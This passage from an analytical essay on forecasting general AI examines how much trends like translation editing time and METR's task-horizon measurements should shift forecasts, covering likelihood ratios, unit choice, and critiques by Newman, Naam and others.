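A steady trend justifies a large update only if it would have been surprising had general AI been far off. To go from 30% to 60%, the forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If she still gives a straight trend a 60% chance in the early case, she has to give it only a 17% chance in the late case. That is hard to defend, because translation companies had better chips, more data and a financial reason to cut editing time whether or not general AI was near. It would be easier to defend if narrow applications of AI had usually stalled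 whenever AI in general stalled, but nobody has shown this for translation.

In the last row, the same line makes early general AI less likely. A forecaster might reason this way if she thinks early general AI would come through acceleration, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. She would then expect editing time to fall faster and faster if early general AI were coming, but it has fallen at a constant rate. She and the first forecaster agree about every point on the graph, so studying it more closely can't settle their disagreement.

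*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) is an example of a forecaster reacting to a trend in this way. Writing in August 2025, Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that progress that year would be very fast, in which case models might by then have had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take people eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, had the same chance on tasks that take a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate. The result therefore favoured moderately faster progress over both the historical rate and very fast progress.

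### Why billions of edits add so little

A larger sample makes the estimate of average editing time more precise, but the forecaster is mostly unsure how editing time relates to general AI. Suppose that in a small, noisy sample, a straight trend looks straight 90% of the time and a crooked one looks straight 30% of the time. Using her original chances of a straight trend, 60% if general AI comes early and 50% if it comes late, the chance of seeing a straight line is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% in the early case and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% in the late case. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, and her forecast rises to 32%.

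With unlimited data, she would know for certain that the trend was straight. The ratio would then be 1.2 and her forecast 34%. Two billion edits can raise her forecast from 32% to 34%, and another two billion would not raise it further.

To learn more about the connection itself, she would need other cases, such as trends in other applications. Ten independent trends, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and raise her forecast from 30% to 73%. But trends in AI are rarely independent. If cheaper computing power drives all ten, most of them add little to the first, and multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence several times.

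### A straight line in one unit is a curve in another

Translated could have measured words per hour, which is 3,600 divided by the TTE, or errors per thousand words instead of seconds per word. The table shows one possible history in all three units, based on a straight line between the company's two published averages. For the errors, it assumes that reading takes one second per word and that the average error took 10 seconds to fix in 2015, 15 at the midpoint and 20 in 2022, because developers removed the easy errors first.

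| Unit | 2015 | Halfway | 2022 | Change in first half | Change in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per word | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Words per hour | 1,029 | 1,309 | 1,800 | +280 | +491 |
| Errors per thousand words | 250 | 117 | 50 | −133 | −67 |

Every row covers the same translators and engines, but progress is steady when measured in seconds, speeds up in words per hour and slows down in errors. Someone who saw only one row might conclude that AI is advancing at a constant rate, accelerating or slowing down, depending on the row.

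The forecast also depends on the unit. A straight line through the 2015 and 2022 values in words per hour rises by 110 a year and reaches parity, at 3,600 words per hour, in 2039. A straight line through the same values in seconds per word reaches parity in 2027. Translated's yearly figures apparently fit a straight line in seconds, which is a reason to prefer that unit for short extrapolations of editing time, but not to treat it as the natural unit for intelligence.

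### METR's task-horizon trend

Forecasters of general AI now rely much more on another trend, METR's task horizon. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to each model's results on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

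The horizon grows exponentially, so the trend looks straight only on a logarithmic scale. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. In November METR added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

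The trend seems relevant to general AI because almost any work can be measured in time. An AI that could do whatever a remote worker does in a month could do much of what companies pay people for. METR's original 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to predict that AI would be able to do one-month software tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, reaching 167 hours would take about two more doublings, or seven months at the recent rate and 14 at the old one. At either rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours before late 2028.

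Some people infer a date for general AI directly from this trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year and says this suggests a median of three years to general AI, even though it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The chart does not measure how close general AI or catastrophe is, but according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used it to claim that general AI is close and pessimists to claim that catastrophe is.

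METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. When reviewers judged the AI's work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, it did much worse. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's original study should have led with its results for the messier half of the longer tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

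The estimates for the best models are also fragile. In March METR (2026) found that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the extra successes would have made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the estimate to just over 7 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

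Such errors matter less for forecasts than they seem to, because growth is exponential. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the model is one doubling behind, so at the recent rate any milestone arrives 3.6 months later. Only very large errors, or a mistake about the growth rate, would change a timeline by years.

### Newman's objection and the replies

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in 2025 that METR's study provides little evidence about general AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. He pointed out that it covered only technical tasks with clear instructions, and that progress on other work could be slower.

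He also thought the horizons looked longer than they were. METR had asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own staff had done, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they didn't know the projects. A task that takes a newcomer 50 minutes might take an experienced colleague 3 to 10. The horizons were also measured at 50% success, and a tool that fails half the time can't replace a worker. At 80% success, they were about five times shorter. Newman multiplied a factor of ten for context by five for reliability and got a 50-fold gap, or 5.6 doublings, which would add 40 months to the timeline at seven months per doubling. He thought that AI at human level across a broad range of tasks was at least ten years away on the old trend, but acknowledged that the newest models were ahead of it.

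One reader replied that the context penalty shrinks as tasks get longer. A month-long project might take a newcomer two months, or six in a difficult field, but not 5 to 18 months. The correction would then be about one doubling, or seven months. Newman agreed that the gap should narrow, though he wasn't sure how to adjust for it. The reader also argued that an AI that could complete month-long programming tasks would be a strong sign of general AI within a few years. Newman agreed, but replied that adding "a few years" to the wait for such an AI still gave a date of 2029 or later, after the most aggressive forecasts.

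Another participant, who had built a timelines model, said the right update depends on what someone believed before. He thought a person who gave general AI a 50% chance by 2027 should lower it slightly, a person at 20–25% should stay there, and a person at 10% or less should probably raise it. On this view, the trend moves forecasts towards a moderate figure. A member of the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people before 2030, recalled feeling slightly relieved when he saw METR's graph. His median date had moved from 2027 to 2028, though mostly for other reasons.

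Newman's correction also matters less at the recent pace. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even the full 50-fold gap takes 20 months to close instead of 40. The faster pace doesn't affect his point about other kinds of work.

### A critic who changed his verdict

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an essay from 2025, criticized using the trend to justify forecasts of general AI before 2030. It objected that the trend line had few data points and that a one-month horizon was too low a standard, since important new ideas take from a month to the length of a doctorate. Extending the line to those lengths gave a date between about 2030 and 2040. People who expected general AI sooner also had to assume that AI would speed up AI research. The critic considered this circular, because it assumes that faster trial and error on current methods will lead to general AI.

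In 2026 the critic added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't say which claim failed. In the original discussion, the critic had listed several observations that would be persuasive, including new insights from language models and METR's results holding up. The trend has held up, but this doesn't answer the argument that long software tasks differ from inventing new ideas. The reversal is better evidence that critics underestimated how long the trend would last than that the trend can predict when general AI will arrive.

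### Naam's evidence from real work

In November 2026 Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared METR's trend with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the models could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrected for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from METR's trend were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer.

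A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half to close if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months. More importantly, Naam argues that they don't double that fast. He reports that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the horizon on the benchmark could reach a month while the horizon on real assignments remains at minutes or hours.

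His comparison has weaknesses. He estimated the longer horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, using a rule that about five points correspond to one doubling, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. The comparison also covers only a few months. And people tend to give a better assistant harder work. If OpenAI's researchers started handing over problems they used to keep for themselves, the success rate at a given task length could stay flat even as the models improved. Testing this would require giving old and new models the same sample of real assignments.

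The closest counter-evidence appeared two weeks before Naam's post, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

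If AI speeds up research that much, it must be useful on real work even though it fails many assignments. Someone who checks every result can discard the failures and still save time. Naam replied that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he cited an analysis by two economists suggesting that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR also acknowledged that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. The two findings are compatible if AI is improving quickly at tasks with a checkable answer and more slowly at everything else.

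METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. It included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

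Reactions to the Anthropic assessment again depended on what people had expected. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it moved many people towards shorter timelines but changed his own only slightly, because he had already expected the acceleration. He says METR's team had not expected it.

### What makes an indicator informative

An indicator is more useful to a forecaster if someone has stated, and preferably tested, how it relates to general ability. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but its connection to general ability is weak. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training, so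 a forecaster who followed only perplexity would have missed nearly all of it.

An indicator also needs room to improve, and it needs separate data for each model version so that slow adoption doesn't obscure changes in the technology. Fixing a date and a definition in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

| Feature | Time to Edit | Task horizon |
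|---|---|---|
| Stated link to general ability | Weak: rests on the conjecture that translation needs general intelligence | Partial: longer tasks cover more of what workers do, but mainly in software |
| No ceiling near the present | Poor: 2 seconds in 2022, with a floor of about 1 | Good in principle, though METR has to keep building longer tasks |
| Data by model version | None published | Good: a separate estimate for each model |
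| Forecast fixed in advance | Partial: a date for parity, but the company later changed the measure | Good for one-month tasks, none for general AI |

The AI 2027 scenario shows the value of a fixed forecast. One of its curves predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would complete tasks that take people four hours with 80% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August of that year, and a reader called this strong evidence against the curve. According to Naam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast seems to have been off by months rather than years.

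Forecasters can likewise discipline their own updates by writing down the likelihoods before the result is known. Suppose a forecaster gives early general AI a 30% chance. She thinks the probability that METR will report a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is 70% if general AI is early and 35% if it is late. Her forecast should rise to about 46% if METR reports one and fall to about 17% if it doesn't.
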